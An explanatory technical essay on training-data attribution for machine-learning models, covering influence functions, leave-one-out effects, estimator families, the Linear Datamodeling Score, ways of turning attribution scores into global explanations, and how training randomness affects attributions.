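# Training-data attribution as a global explanation of a trained model: what it would have to be robust to, and what would make it interpretable

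## What training-data attribution measures

Training-data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each part of a machine-learning model's training data contributed to something the trained model does. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters, usually in many small steps, until the function performs well on a collection of examples. Because the examples shape the parameters, which determine the model's outputs, everything the model does depends in some way on its training data.

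*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists four main uses of attribution: choosing training data, finding where a model learned a fact, poisoning models or defending them against poisoning, and paying the people whose data was used. Attribution is also part of interpretability research, which tries to make neural networks' decisions understandable to people. According to *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a page in the documentation for the Quanda software, early interpretability work mostly highlighted the parts of an input responsible for a prediction. Critics found those highlights unreliable and hard to understand, and researchers turned to concepts, to the network's internal mechanisms and, more recently, to the training data.

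Attribution methods are not mature, and Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call finding the most influential data behind an output "a fundamental open problem". Most methods score one training example against one output. Whether many such scores could explain a whole model depends a good deal on what a single score measures.

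### Behaviour as a function of the data

We can state the question exactly using notation from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). Given a pool of $n$ training examples, $z_1$ to $z_n$, a vector $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$ with one weight per example describes a dataset. During training, the algorithm multiplies each example's loss (a measure of how badly the model does on that example) by the example's weight. An example with weight 1 counts as usual, one with weight 0.5 counts half, and one with weight 0 is absent. The full dataset is the vector of ones, $\mathbf{1}$.

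The learning algorithm $A$ turns $\mathbf{w}$ into a set of parameters $\theta$. Everything else about the training set-up, such as the architecture and the size of the steps, counts as part of $A$. A measurement function $\phi$ then turns the parameters into a single number, the behaviour under study: the loss on a test question, say, or the rate of toxic replies over a thousand prompts. Chaining the two gives the function that attribution is about:

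$$f(\mathbf{w}) = \phi(A(\mathbf{w}))$$

In words, $f$ takes a choice of training data and returns the behaviour of the model that results. (This presupposes that the same data always yields the same model, which holds only if one fixes the random elements of training.)

In Ilyas and Engstrom's example of linear regression, $A$ fits the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, $\phi$ is the squared error on one test point, and $f$ has an explicit formula. For a neural network there is no such formula, so finding the value of $f$ at a new $\mathbf{w}$ requires training the model again, which takes a lot of compute if the model is large. An estimator is therefore a function $\hat{f}$ that approximates $f$ and is quick to compute.

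In this notation, the user chooses the behaviour to explain, $\phi$, and the unit that carries a weight. The unit is usually an individual example, but Deng and colleagues list work that uses units as small as single tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) and as large as whole domains of data.

### The leave-one-out effect and the influence function

The most direct way to find out what an example did is to train again without it. The leave-one-out effect of example $i$ is the resulting change in the behaviour:

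$$\Delta_i = f(\mathbf{1} - \mathbf{e}_i) - f(\mathbf{1})$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so that subtracting it sets $w_i$ to 0. Suppose the behaviour is the loss on a test question. A positive $\Delta_i$ then means that the model does worse on the question without the example, so the example had been helping. Sign conventions vary between methods, and some flip the sign so that a positive score always marks a helpful example.

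Computing $\Delta_i$ for every example takes $n$ extra training runs. The influence function avoids them by replacing $f$ with a straight line. Instead of taking an example out, one works out how fast the behaviour changes as the example's weight moves slightly away from 1, and then extends that slope all the way to 0. As a formula this is the first-order Taylor approximation:

$$\hat{f}(\mathbf{w}) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1)$$

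with the slopes $\partial f / \partial w_i$ taken at $\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{1}$. Those slopes are the influence function. The tool comes from robust statistics, and in 2017 Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning.

What makes it practical is that, under certain conditions, the slope has a closed form. At the end of training the parameters sit at a minimum of the average loss, where the gradient (the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter) is zero. Raise the weight of $z_i$ a little and the minimum shifts. How far it shifts depends on how hard $z_i$ pulls, which is the gradient of its own loss, and on how stiff the average loss is around the minimum, which is its curvature. ICLR Blogposts' *Unraveling The Impact of Training Samples*, a tutorial from 2024, works through the algebra line by line. The outcome, in the notation used above, is

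$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters after training on the full dataset, and $\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$ at those parameters. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts it into a change in the parameters, which is scaled up in directions where the loss curves gently and down where it curves sharply. The factor $\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the behaviour, and $\top$ marks an inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results to give the change in behaviour. The minus sign appears because giving an example extra weight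 moves the parameters in a direction that lowers its loss.

Removing the example changes $w_i$ by $-1$, so the estimate of the leave-one-out effect is the same expression with a plus sign.

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and that training reaches that point, but neither assumption holds for deep networks.

### The mean of three numbers

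A model with one parameter illustrates all of this. Let the training data be the numbers 2, 4 and 9, let the loss on a number $z$ be $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, and let the behaviour be $\theta$ itself. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the trained model is $\hat\theta = 5$.

Take out the 9. The mean of 2 and 4 is 3, so the leave-one-out effect is $-2$.

Now the influence function. The gradient of the loss on 9 is $\hat\theta - 9 = -4$. The second derivative of the average loss is 1, so $H^{-1} = 1$, and the slope of the behaviour is also 1 because the behaviour is the parameter. With $n = 3$ the estimate is $-(9-5)/3$, or about $-1.33$. It has the right sign but is a third too small, and the same thing happens with the other two numbers:

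| Example removed | Mean of the rest | Leave-one-out effect | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | +1.5 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 5.5 | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| 9 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −1.33 |

If the 9 has weight $t$ and the other two examples keep weight 1, the weighted mean is $(6 + 9t)/(2 + t)$, and its slope is $12/(2+t)^2$. The slope rises from 1.33 at $t = 1$ to 3 at $t = 0$. The influence function uses the slope at $t = 1$ for the whole distance, so it misses a third of the effect of removing the 9. The estimate is close for a small change: at $t = 0.9$, the true change is $-0.138$ and the straight line gives $-0.133$. It is worse for full removal because removing one of only three examples is a large change.

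The influence function underestimates the effect because it uses the Hessian, or curvature, of the loss over all three numbers. Removing the 9 leaves only two terms in the loss, and the curvature drops from 1 to 2/3. Deng and colleagues describe a close relative of the influence function, the one-step Newton update, which uses the Hessian of the loss without the removed example. Here it divides $-1.33$ by $2/3$ and gives exactly $-2$, though it is exact only because this loss is quadratic. For a mean of $n$ numbers, the influence function always recovers $(n-1)/n$ of the true effect, so with a thousand numbers the error is 0.1%.

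A different behaviour can add a second error. Let $\phi$ be the loss on a test number 6. Before the removal it is $\tfrac12(5-6)^2 = 0.5$, and afterwards it is $\tfrac12(3-6)^2 = 4.5$, a rise of 4. The formula gives a rise of 1.33. Even with the correct shift in the mean, $-2$, a linear approximation to $\phi$ would give a rise of only 2. The formula therefore makes two linear approximations, one for how the parameters respond to the data and another for how the behaviour responds to the parameters.

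### Four families of estimator

For a real network, $H$ is too large to store, let alone invert. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries. Most estimators therefore avoid storing or inverting the full matrix.

Datamodels, which Ilyas and co-workers introduced in 2022, score training examples by retraining the model rather than by taking derivatives. The method trains a model on each of many random subsets of the training data and records each model's behaviour. A linear regression then predicts the behaviour from which examples were in the subset, and each example's coefficient is its score. Data Shapley, a related method from game theory, averages the effect of adding an example over subsets of every size. Deng and colleagues judge that most methods of that kind need too much computation for generative models, since the number of training runs grows at least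 in proportion to the size of the dataset.

Gradient similarity needs only one training run. The best-known method, TracIn, uses several checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training). At each checkpoint, it takes the inner product of the training example's gradient and the behaviour's gradient, then multiplies it by the step size. The score is the sum over checkpoints. The idea is that a training step on an example moves the parameters against its gradient, and so lowers the loss on any query whose gradient points the same way.

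Curvature-corrected gradients use an approximation of the factor $H^{-1}$. EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. TRAK uses random projection to compress every gradient to tens of thousands of numbers, which makes the matrix easy to invert, and averages over several models. TrackStar combines projection and curvature correction with scaling every gradient to the same length, and has been run on language models with 8 billion parameters. In the example of the mean, curvature is a single number and only rescales the scores, but with many parameters it can change their order.

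Differentiation through training, or unrolling, uses the chain rule to trace how a small change in $w_i$ affects the final model, starting from the step where the example appears. This is possible because each step computes new parameters from old ones by a known rule. Unrolling does not require a convex loss or training that reaches a minimum, but it does require storing or recomputing the intermediate states. SOURCE, an unrolling method, reduces this work by dividing the run into segments and treating the curvature as constant within each. MAGIC computes the slope $\partial f/\partial \mathbf{w}$ exactly if the training procedure is smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the slope. Many standard procedures must be modified to make them smooth.

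A few methods fall outside these families. Berdoz and colleagues reverse the problem by training the finished model a little towards a generated text and a little away from it, and measuring how the loss on each training example changes.

Deng and colleagues find that researchers estimating influence functions for large models have settled on combining projection with an approximate Hessian. They say it is unclear whether, after that many shortcuts, the result still approximates the leave-one-out effect or measures something else.

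### The Linear Datamodeling Score

The standard way to check an estimator against real retraining is the Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS), which Park and colleagues proposed in 2023 along with TRAK. One draws $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, each containing a fixed fraction of it, trains a model on each, and measures the behaviour. For every subset one also adds up the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it, which gives the estimator's prediction. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

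$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{ f(\mathbf{w}_{S_j}) \big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \big\{ \textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i \big\}_{j=1}^m \Big)$$

where $\mathbf{w}_{S_j}$ has weight 1 for the examples in $S_j$ and 0 for the rest. With several queries, one averages the score over them.

A score of 1 means that the estimator puts the subsets in exactly the same order as retraining does. A score of 0 means that its order bears no relation to the real one. At a score of 0.5, if the predicted and actual values are both roughly normally distributed, the estimator orders a random pair of subsets correctly about two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing. A negative score means that the predicted order tends to be the reverse of the real one.

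The LDS measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. For example, the mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5, and the subsets of size two have means 3, 5.5 and 6.5. The influence function predicts 3.67, 5.33 and 6 for these subsets. The predictions are all wrong but in the right order, so the LDS is 1. A high LDS therefore supports claims about which data matters more, but not claims about how much the behaviour would change. Because its definition sums over examples, the LDS also assumes that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects.

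The LDS is attractive because it takes relatively little compute. According to Deng and colleagues, tens to hundreds of retrained models are enough, whatever the size of the dataset, though even that many is infeasible for the largest language models.

LDS varies widely between methods. Ilyas and Engstrom report that when they dropped random 1% subsets from the training data of a small image classifier, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 and existing methods reached 0.25. With a 2-billion-parameter language model and its instruction-tuning data, MAGIC reached 0.97 and existing methods did no better than guessing. These figures come from MAGIC's own developers, who held the random elements of training fixed. Dropping only 1% of the data also keeps $\mathbf{w}$ close to $\mathbf{1}$, where a linear approximation to $f$ is most accurate. An LDS for subsets of half the data is not comparable with these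 figures, because that test is different and probably harder.

### Shaping an answer and supporting it

In work on language models, "attribution" can also mean citing a source that supports an answer, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. A web page that a chatbot cites may have had nothing to do with why the model gave its answer.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the two meanings corroborative and contributive attribution. A source is a corroborative attribution for an answer if its content supports the answer, for instance because the answer follows logically from it. The source need not be in the training data, and if a different model gave the same answer, the same sources would corroborate it. A contributive attribution has to come from the training data, and to test for one we compare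 the trained model with the model that training without the source would have produced. In the notation above, contributive attribution concerns $f(\mathbf{w})$, while a corroborative score does not depend on $\mathbf{w}$.

In Worledge and colleagues' running example, a model answers a question about the moon's diameter with "3,475 kilometers". An astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer. But if the training data held thousands of such pages, removing one would probably change nothing, so its leave-one-out effect would be close to zero. Conversely, estimators sometimes give high scores to documents whose content is irrelevant to the query. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a document that both matches the output word for word and has a large influence on it is a sign of memorisation.

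They use the same example to criticise loss as a measure of behaviour. Suppose that without some document the model would have answered "3,475,000 meters". The loss on the original wording might change a lot, even though the two answers mean the same thing. They propose counting a source as contributive only if removing it changes what the answer claims, for example to "At least 3,000 kilometers". The attribution methods they reviewed used the loss, so a large score may reflect a change of phrasing.

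Experiments on fact tracing, the search for the training documents from which a model learned a fact, show that the distinction matters in practice. Deng and colleagues report that attribution methods are often worse than BM25, a simple search formula based on shared words, at finding the documents that state the fact. But when Park and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model, removing those chosen by their attribution method, TRAK, hurt performance more than removing those chosen by BM25, and more even than removing the documents that did state the fact. In the small model they tested, TRAK was therefore better than BM25 at finding the documents that affected the model's performance, although it was worse at finding those that stated the fact. This difference between influential and supporting documents may partly reflect the weakness of such models, since Deng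 and colleagues cite later work on TrackStar in which the two coincide more often as language models improve.

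## What would make an attribution a global explanation

An attribution score connects one piece of training data with one behaviour. Even if we had accurate scores for every document behind a model's answer about the moon's diameter, we would not know where the model learned to add, refuse a request or write in French. Explaining the whole model means combining many scores, and the result depends heavily on how we combine them.

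### Local and global explanation

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of methods that explain models through examples, calls a method local if it explains one decision and global if it gives insight into the model's general behaviour. Before anyone can check an explanation against a model's general behaviour, they have to specify which inputs that covers, such as everything customers ask a bank's chatbot in a year, or all the images one hospital takes for an x-ray classifier. A global explanation has to account for what the model does across that whole range.

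Poché and colleagues point out that one can look for the training examples behind a single prediction or for those with the most influence on the model in general. They also discuss prototypes, which are examples that represent a class or a dataset. Most methods pick prototypes without using the model, so these prototypes summarise the data and are not attributions. Such a method would pick the same prototypes for two models trained on the same data, even if the models behaved quite differently.

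Another way to get a global explanation is to attribute a behaviour that already covers many inputs. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2024) trace the average cost of recourse back to training examples. In a model that decides on loans, the cost of recourse is how much a rejected applicant's details would have to change for the model to approve the loan, and the average is taken over all rejected applicants. The attribution produces a single list of training examples for this model-wide average. But the average can stay the same while recourse becomes easier for one group and harder for another, so Artelt and Hammer separately attribute the gap between two protected groups.

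A model has countless behaviours, so a global explanation has to cover many at once. It could be a list of the training examples that moved the model's parameters most, a list of the examples with the largest total effect across many queries, or a compact map from kinds of data to kinds of behaviour.

### Examples that moved the parameters most

Removing example $i$ shifts the parameters by roughly $\frac1n H^{-1}g_i$, where $g_i = \nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the example's loss. The length of that shift is proportional to $\|H^{-1}g_i\|$, which looks like a natural measure of the example's overall importance and requires no query.

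Ranking training examples by influence fills the top of the list with outliers and mislabelled examples, because examples that the model fits badly have larger gradients than those it fits well. These examples shift the parameters so much that they also get high scores on queries that have little to do with them. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured this in *RelatIF* with a simple linear classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When they found the training image with the largest positive influence on each of 10,000 test images, they got only 2,704 different training images. On average, the classifier gave the labels of these images a probability of 17%.

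RelatIF (short for relative influence) is their remedy, and it limits how much an example may affect the model as a whole. Write the training loss as an average in which each example has a share of $1/n$, and let $\varepsilon_i$ be a change to example $i$'s share, which gives the new parameters $\theta_{i,\varepsilon_i}$. The problem is to find the example that can change the loss on a test item most, while the parameters move by no more than a fixed distance $\delta$:

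$$\arg\max_i\ \max_{\varepsilon_i}\ \big|\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta_{i,\varepsilon_i}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}};\hat\theta)\big| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta_{i,\varepsilon_i}-\hat\theta\|^2 \le \delta^2$$

The usual linear approximation makes this easy to solve. The parameters move by $-\varepsilon_i H^{-1}g_i$, so the constraint allows $|\varepsilon_i|$ to reach $\delta/\|H^{-1}g_i\|$. The test loss changes by $|\varepsilon_i\,\mathcal{I}_i|$, where $\mathcal{I}_i = g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i$ is the ordinary influence. The largest permitted change is therefore $\delta\,|\mathcal{I}_i|/\|H^{-1}g_i\|$, and since $\delta$ is the same for every example we can drop it and rank by

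$$\frac{|\mathcal{I}_i|}{\|H^{-1}g_i\|}$$

Ordinary influence depends on both the direction and the length of the parameter shift. RelatIF divides by the length, which leaves only the direction. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and a query depends only on the first. An outlier that shifts the parameters by (3, 4) has an influence of 3 on this query, and a typical example that shifts them by (1, 0) has an influence of 1. The outlier's shift has length 5, so its relative influence is 0.6, compared with 1 for the typical example. On a query that depends only on the second parameter, the outlier has an influence of 4 and a relative influence of 0.8, and a typical example with the shift (0, 1) scores 1 on both. The outlier therefore ranks first for both queries by ordinary influence, but for neither by relative influence.

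On MNIST, RelatIF raised the number of different training images to 8,582 and their average probability to 93%. Barshan and colleagues also checked the effects by retraining. For each of 100 test images, they removed the top training image and retrained with the same random seed. Removing the image ranked first by ordinary influence changed the test loss by 0.0106 on average and moved the parameters by 0.039. Removing RelatIF's top image changed the test loss by 0.0084 and moved the parameters by only 0.004. The difference in test loss is within the error bars, but the difference in parameter movement is far outside them.

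RelatIF limits global influence because it is meant for local explanation, and Barshan and colleagues want explanations of single predictions that users will accept. Ranking training examples by global influence, the quantity that RelatIF divides by, would give a poor account of what the model learned. Barshan and colleagues' classifier reads about 92% of test digits correctly, presumably because of thousands of ordinary digits that each move the parameters very little, and such a ranking would put those digits near the bottom. The ranking is still useful for cleaning a dataset, and they say that a data scientist who suspects bad data may well want to see the examples that ordinary influence finds.

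The models in those experiments were small. The image network for colour photographs, for example, had about 24,000 parameters. But Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, found the same pattern in music generators with up to 3.3 billion trainable parameters. In every case, the scores contained a part common to all the generated pieces. They were interested in paying musicians for training data. If payment followed the raw scores, some of every payment would go to the same few recordings, whatever the model had generated.

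### Examples that matter most over many queries

A large shift in the parameters may not change any output that anyone cares about, so it makes more sense to measure a training example's importance by its effect on the model's behaviour. To do this for many behaviours at once, we can arrange the scores in an attribution matrix, with one row per training example and one column per behaviour. Each row then shows one example's effect on all of these behaviours, and each column is an ordinary local attribution.

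To turn the matrix into a ranking, one has to reduce each row to a single number. Take two sources of data and three behaviours, with positive scores where the source improved the behaviour:

| Source | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 3 |

By the sum, source B comes first and source A did nothing. By the sum of squares, A comes first by a wide margin.

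Both totals are correct. The sum gives a source's effect on the three behaviours combined, which is the same as attributing a single behaviour defined as their total. It is the right total for anyone who cares only about average performance. But it cancels A's help with behaviour 1 against its harm to behaviour 2, so it misses the source that did most to shape the model. The sum of squares includes both of A's effects but discards their signs, so a source with scores of −4 and −4 would get the same total as A. It also favours concentrated effects, so a source would need 32 effects the size of B's to match A's two.

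The weight of each column matters too. Suppose behaviour 3 made up 98% of what users ask for and the other two 1% each. The weighted sum of squares would then be 0.32 for A and 1 for B, which would reverse their order. Some queries also produce larger scores overall. To stop these queries from dominating, Han and colleagues rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before averaging along the rows. A list of "the most influential training data" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses which behaviours count and by how much.

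Ranking by the sum of squares also brings the outliers back. Barshan and colleagues give a second version of RelatIF that limits the expected squared change in loss, over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, instead of the movement of the parameters. That expectation is a mean of squares along a row of the attribution matrix, with a column for each label the model might predict on each training input. In their derivation it equals $\varepsilon_i^2\, g_i^\top F^{-1} g_i$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which is closely related to the Hessian. Apart from the factor $\varepsilon_i^2$, this is the example's influence on its own loss. Examples with a high loss have a large influence on themselves, so ranking by the sum of squares over a broad set of queries will tend to put the same unusual examples on top as ranking by parameter movement.

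Any ranking gives each example a single number, and readers cannot tell from that number which behaviours the example affected. Using a different formula for the total would therefore not help much.

### A compact map from data to behaviour

We need the matrix to keep the link between data and behaviour, but it is too large to read. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, it has a row for each of the 50,000 training images and a column for each of the 10,000 test images, which makes 500 million cells. A global explanation would therefore have to compress the matrix, replacing the rows with a few groups of training examples and the columns with a few groups of behaviours. The usual tools for this are clustering and principal component analysis.

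Clustering groups behaviours with similar columns and describes each group by its average column. Han and colleagues use it to split every score into three parts. The global part is the example's average score over all queries, the group part is its average over the query's cluster minus the global part, and the specific part is the remainder. Suppose an example scores 5 and 3 on the two queries in one cluster, and 1 and −1 on the two queries in another. The global part is the overall average, 2. The cluster averages are 4 and 0, so the group parts are +2 and −2. The specific parts are then +1, −1, +1 and −1. The squared scores add up to 36, of which the global part contributes 16, the group parts 16 and the specific parts 4. The global and group parts together account for 32/36, or 89%, of the sum of squared scores.

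Because the shares always add up to 1, they measure how much of the matrix a summary keeps. A user can raise that share artificially by adding clusters, which always leaves less for the specific part, and even random numbers would show a small group share. To test whether the parts corresponded to anything real, Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 training clips (10% of the data) that scored highest on one part, fine-tuned the model again, and compared the result with that of removing 3,000 random clips. They report that each part affected the model's behaviour within its scope. For example, removing clips with high group scores affected that group of outputs.

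Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for patterns that can be mixed. It approximates the attribution matrix $T$ as a sum of simple matrices:

$$T \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

In each term, $u_k$ holds one weight per training example and $v_k$ holds one weight per behaviour. The term describes a mixture of data that increases some behaviours and decreases others, and $s_k$ is its strength. (PCA normally subtracts averages first, but the idea is essentially the same.) The first $r$ terms capture a fraction $\sum_{k\le r}s_k^2 / \sum_k s_k^2$ of the total squared scores.

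In the matrix of sources A and B, the inner product of the two rows is $4 - 4 + 0 = 0$, so each row is its own component, with squared strengths of 32 and 3. Keeping only the stronger component, source A, captures 32/35, or 91%, of the squared scores. But source A has no effect on behaviour 3, so the summary's coverage is 94% for behaviours 1 and 2 and 0% for behaviour 3. The overall 91% does not show this difference.

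In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues tried both tools on CIFAR-10. To obtain datamodel scores, they trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of the training set, and several times as many on subsets of other sizes. When they removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images and retrained, the changes predicted by the scores had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the actual changes. They then used each image's list of 50,000 scores, which they called its datamodel embedding, as a description of the image.

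Clustering these descriptions grouped images that looked alike. PCA gave components whose extreme images shared visible features, such as a pose and a colour scheme, and the same features appeared in test images not used in the analysis. Images at opposite ends of a component often shared these features but had different labels, which suggests that some training images help with one kind of picture at the expense of another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by retraining without the training images that mattered most to a component. As expected, accuracy fell on the images at one end and rose on those at the other.

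A global explanation based on datamodel embeddings would need many components. The 500 strongest components explained only 50% of the variation in the embeddings, whereas 10 components explained 90% of the variation in the network's own last-layer representation of the images. Ilyas and colleagues count this as a strength because datamodel embeddings are richer, but it also makes a short explanation harder to get, since a reader would have to understand 500 patterns to account for half the variation. Some of the unexplained variation is probably estimation error, but even the 76th component showed a recognisable visual theme.

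Ilyas and colleagues also found that the size of the random subsets, which the experimenter chooses, affects whether the scores reflect the influence of large groups of similar images or of only a few images. They suggest that when the subsets are large, leaving out one photograph of a plane against a blue sky makes little difference because many similar ones remain, so each may get a score close to zero even if the group as a whole matters a good deal. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out the whole group, and its effect is then spread across the scores of its members. Large subsets are better suited to predictions that depend on only a few training images.

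Few people can train hundreds of thousands of models. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, cluster behaviours with a single trained model. Their method, InfEmbed, approximates the inverse Hessian as $M\Lambda^{-1}M^\top$, where $M$ is a narrow matrix and $\Lambda$ is diagonal, and gives each example $z$ the short vector

$$\mu(z) = \Lambda^{-1/2}M^\top\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

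A training example's influence on a test example is the inner product of their vectors. Test examples with similar vectors therefore have similar columns in the attribution matrix, so one can cluster columns of any length by clustering vectors of about 100 numbers. Wang and colleagues call this the first use of influence functions for global explainability, though they apply it only to a model's mistakes, looking for clusters in which the model is "wrong for the same reason".

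One of Wang and colleagues' clusters, from an image classifier, mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training images that had done most to cause these mistakes all contained a clock hand, which looks a little like a snake. In another experiment, they added a tag, a stripe or a blur to all the training x-rays of one age group and left the test x-rays clean, so that the model would rely on the mark and fail without it. In all three cases, the worst cluster consisted of x-rays from that age group, and about 80% of the most harmful training examples for that cluster had the added mark.

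Their figures also allow a rough estimate of coverage. A text classifier that sorted news stories into four categories made 475 mistakes, and nine clusters contained about 438 of them, or 92%. For the image classifier, which had 1,000 categories, 25 clusters contained about 620 of some 1,550 mistakes, or 40%. The thresholds for a cluster differed, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. The 92% is also less impressive than it sounds, because four categories allow only twelve kinds of confusion and the clusters tend to group examples by which category the model mistook for which. A simple table of confusions might have covered nearly as much.

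Clustering and PCA start from a list of queries, so they cannot reveal a behaviour missing from that list. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, which finds a type of error only if the test data contain it. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) uses no queries. It takes the gradient of each training document, corrects it for curvature much as InfEmbed does, and scales it to length 1 so that outliers cannot dominate. It then searches for a set of directions, called atoms, such that every gradient is approximately a mixture of a few of them. Documents that share an atom push the model in a common direction.

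Rosser applied this to 5,000 instruction-response pairs used to fine-tune a language model with 4 billion parameters, and measured each atom's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the gradients of its top documents. Of 500 atoms, 43 had a coherence above 0.1 and only 5 were above 0.5. The five most coherent atoms corresponded to types of task rather than topics: short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. Rosser regards most of the other atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures.

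Rosser tested whether atoms controlled behaviour by adding five of them to the model's parameters or subtracting them. One atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and another cut requests for missing input from 50% to 0%. The bulleted-list atom had a coherence of only 0.103, so coherence is not a reliable guide to which atoms matter. These tests show that a direction in parameter space controls a behaviour, but they do not test the attribution claim that the model would lack the behaviour if it were retrained without the documents behind the atom.

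Another recent line of work measures susceptibilities, which are the responses of a small language model's parts to slight changes in the data. *Structural Inference* (2025) applied PCA to the susceptibilities for individual tokens. The strongest component related to dividing text into words, and another matched induction, the model's ability to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) clustered tokens by susceptibility, on the premise that tokens that continue the same kind of pattern should have similar susceptibilities.

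*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) tests the induction component by comparing how much variation it explains in different models. It explained 2.24% in the original model and 2.96% in a baseline model, but only 0.98% in a model whose training data lacked induction patterns. The component evidently tracks something real, but a global explanation consisting only of this component would omit about 97% of the variation.

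### What the data cannot explain

A more basic objection to explaining a model by its training data is that the data are only one cause of what the model does. The architecture, the optimiser and chance also contribute, and the notation $f(\mathbf{w}) = \phi(A(\mathbf{w}))$ hides them all inside $A$.

How much a data point affects a fitted model can depend on the loss function, which is not part of the data. Suppose we fit a single number to 2, 4 and 9. The best fit is the mean, 5, if we use squared error, and the median, 4, if we use absolute error. If we change the 9 to 90, the mean rises to 32 but the median stays at 4.

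*ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) found the same thing in neural networks. Its method compares two learning algorithms on one dataset. For each test image, it computes datamodel scores under both algorithms and subtracts from the first set of scores the component parallel to the second. The remainder shows reliance on training data that is specific to the first algorithm. PCA then finds the main patterns in these remainders. A person looks at the images at the extremes of each pattern, guesses the feature they share, and adds that feature to random images to test whether the two kinds of model react differently.

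One comparison used animal classifiers trained with and without data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. Augmentation raised accuracy from 81% to 89%, but pasting a spider web onto random images raised the augmented models' confidence in "spider" by 15%, compared with 1% for the others. In a second comparison, a yellow patch raised bird classifiers' confidence in "land bird" by 12% if they had trained from scratch, and lowered it by 4% if they had first trained on a larger dataset. In a third, a small pattern resembling windows raised confidence in "truck" by 7% after training with a small step size and by 2% with a larger one.

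So the training images alone did not determine that the model would treat webs as evidence for spiders. We also cannot attribute some percentage of the web effect to the images and the rest to augmentation, because each had its effect through the other. A data attribution can explain how the behaviour depends on the data under one particular algorithm. This dependence might be different under another algorithm, and Shah and colleagues use that difference to find out what the algorithm contributes.

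The usual reply is that a partial explanation can still be useful. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats attribution to training data, to input features and to the model's internal components as three ways to explain the same output. On this view, nobody should expect one of them to explain everything that the three explain together. *ExPLAIND* (2025) tries to combine several kinds of attribution in one calculation, with scores that can be summed by training example, parameter or training step. The scores apply to one specific training run.

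I find no fault with a partial explanation as such.

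## Why retraining on the same data gives different attributions

A trained model depends on the architecture, the optimiser and chance as well as the data. Chance is the most awkward of these because the random elements usually differ between training runs, even when the architecture and optimiser stay the same. The same data then produces a different model, with different influence scores. Retraining without an example should show which scores are right, but it is subject to the same randomness.

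### Where the noise comes from

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists sources of randomness in training. A network starts from random parameter values and is trained on examples in a shuffled order. Many training set-ups also randomly flip or crop each image, or switch off random parts of the network at each step (dropout). Even when all of these are fixed, low-level GPU software may not repeat a calculation exactly, because exact repetition is slower.

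Researchers measured the effect of each source of randomness by training 100 copies of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for each source, varying that source and fixing the others. The classifier was right about 90% of the time. Two copies that differed only in their starting parameters disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. The figure was 10.5% for two copies that differed only in low-level arithmetic, and 10.7% when all the sources varied at once.

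The effects of the different sources of randomness do not add together, because training is unstable and almost any disturbance grows to about the same size. Summers and Dinneen trained two copies of a model that differed in a single weight, by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the data, one copy had an accuracy of 41% and the other 31%. Both ended near 90%, but when Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with many different weights, the final models varied nearly as much as they did with all the other sources combined. Linear models did not show this instability, because their loss has a single lowest point and every run finds it.

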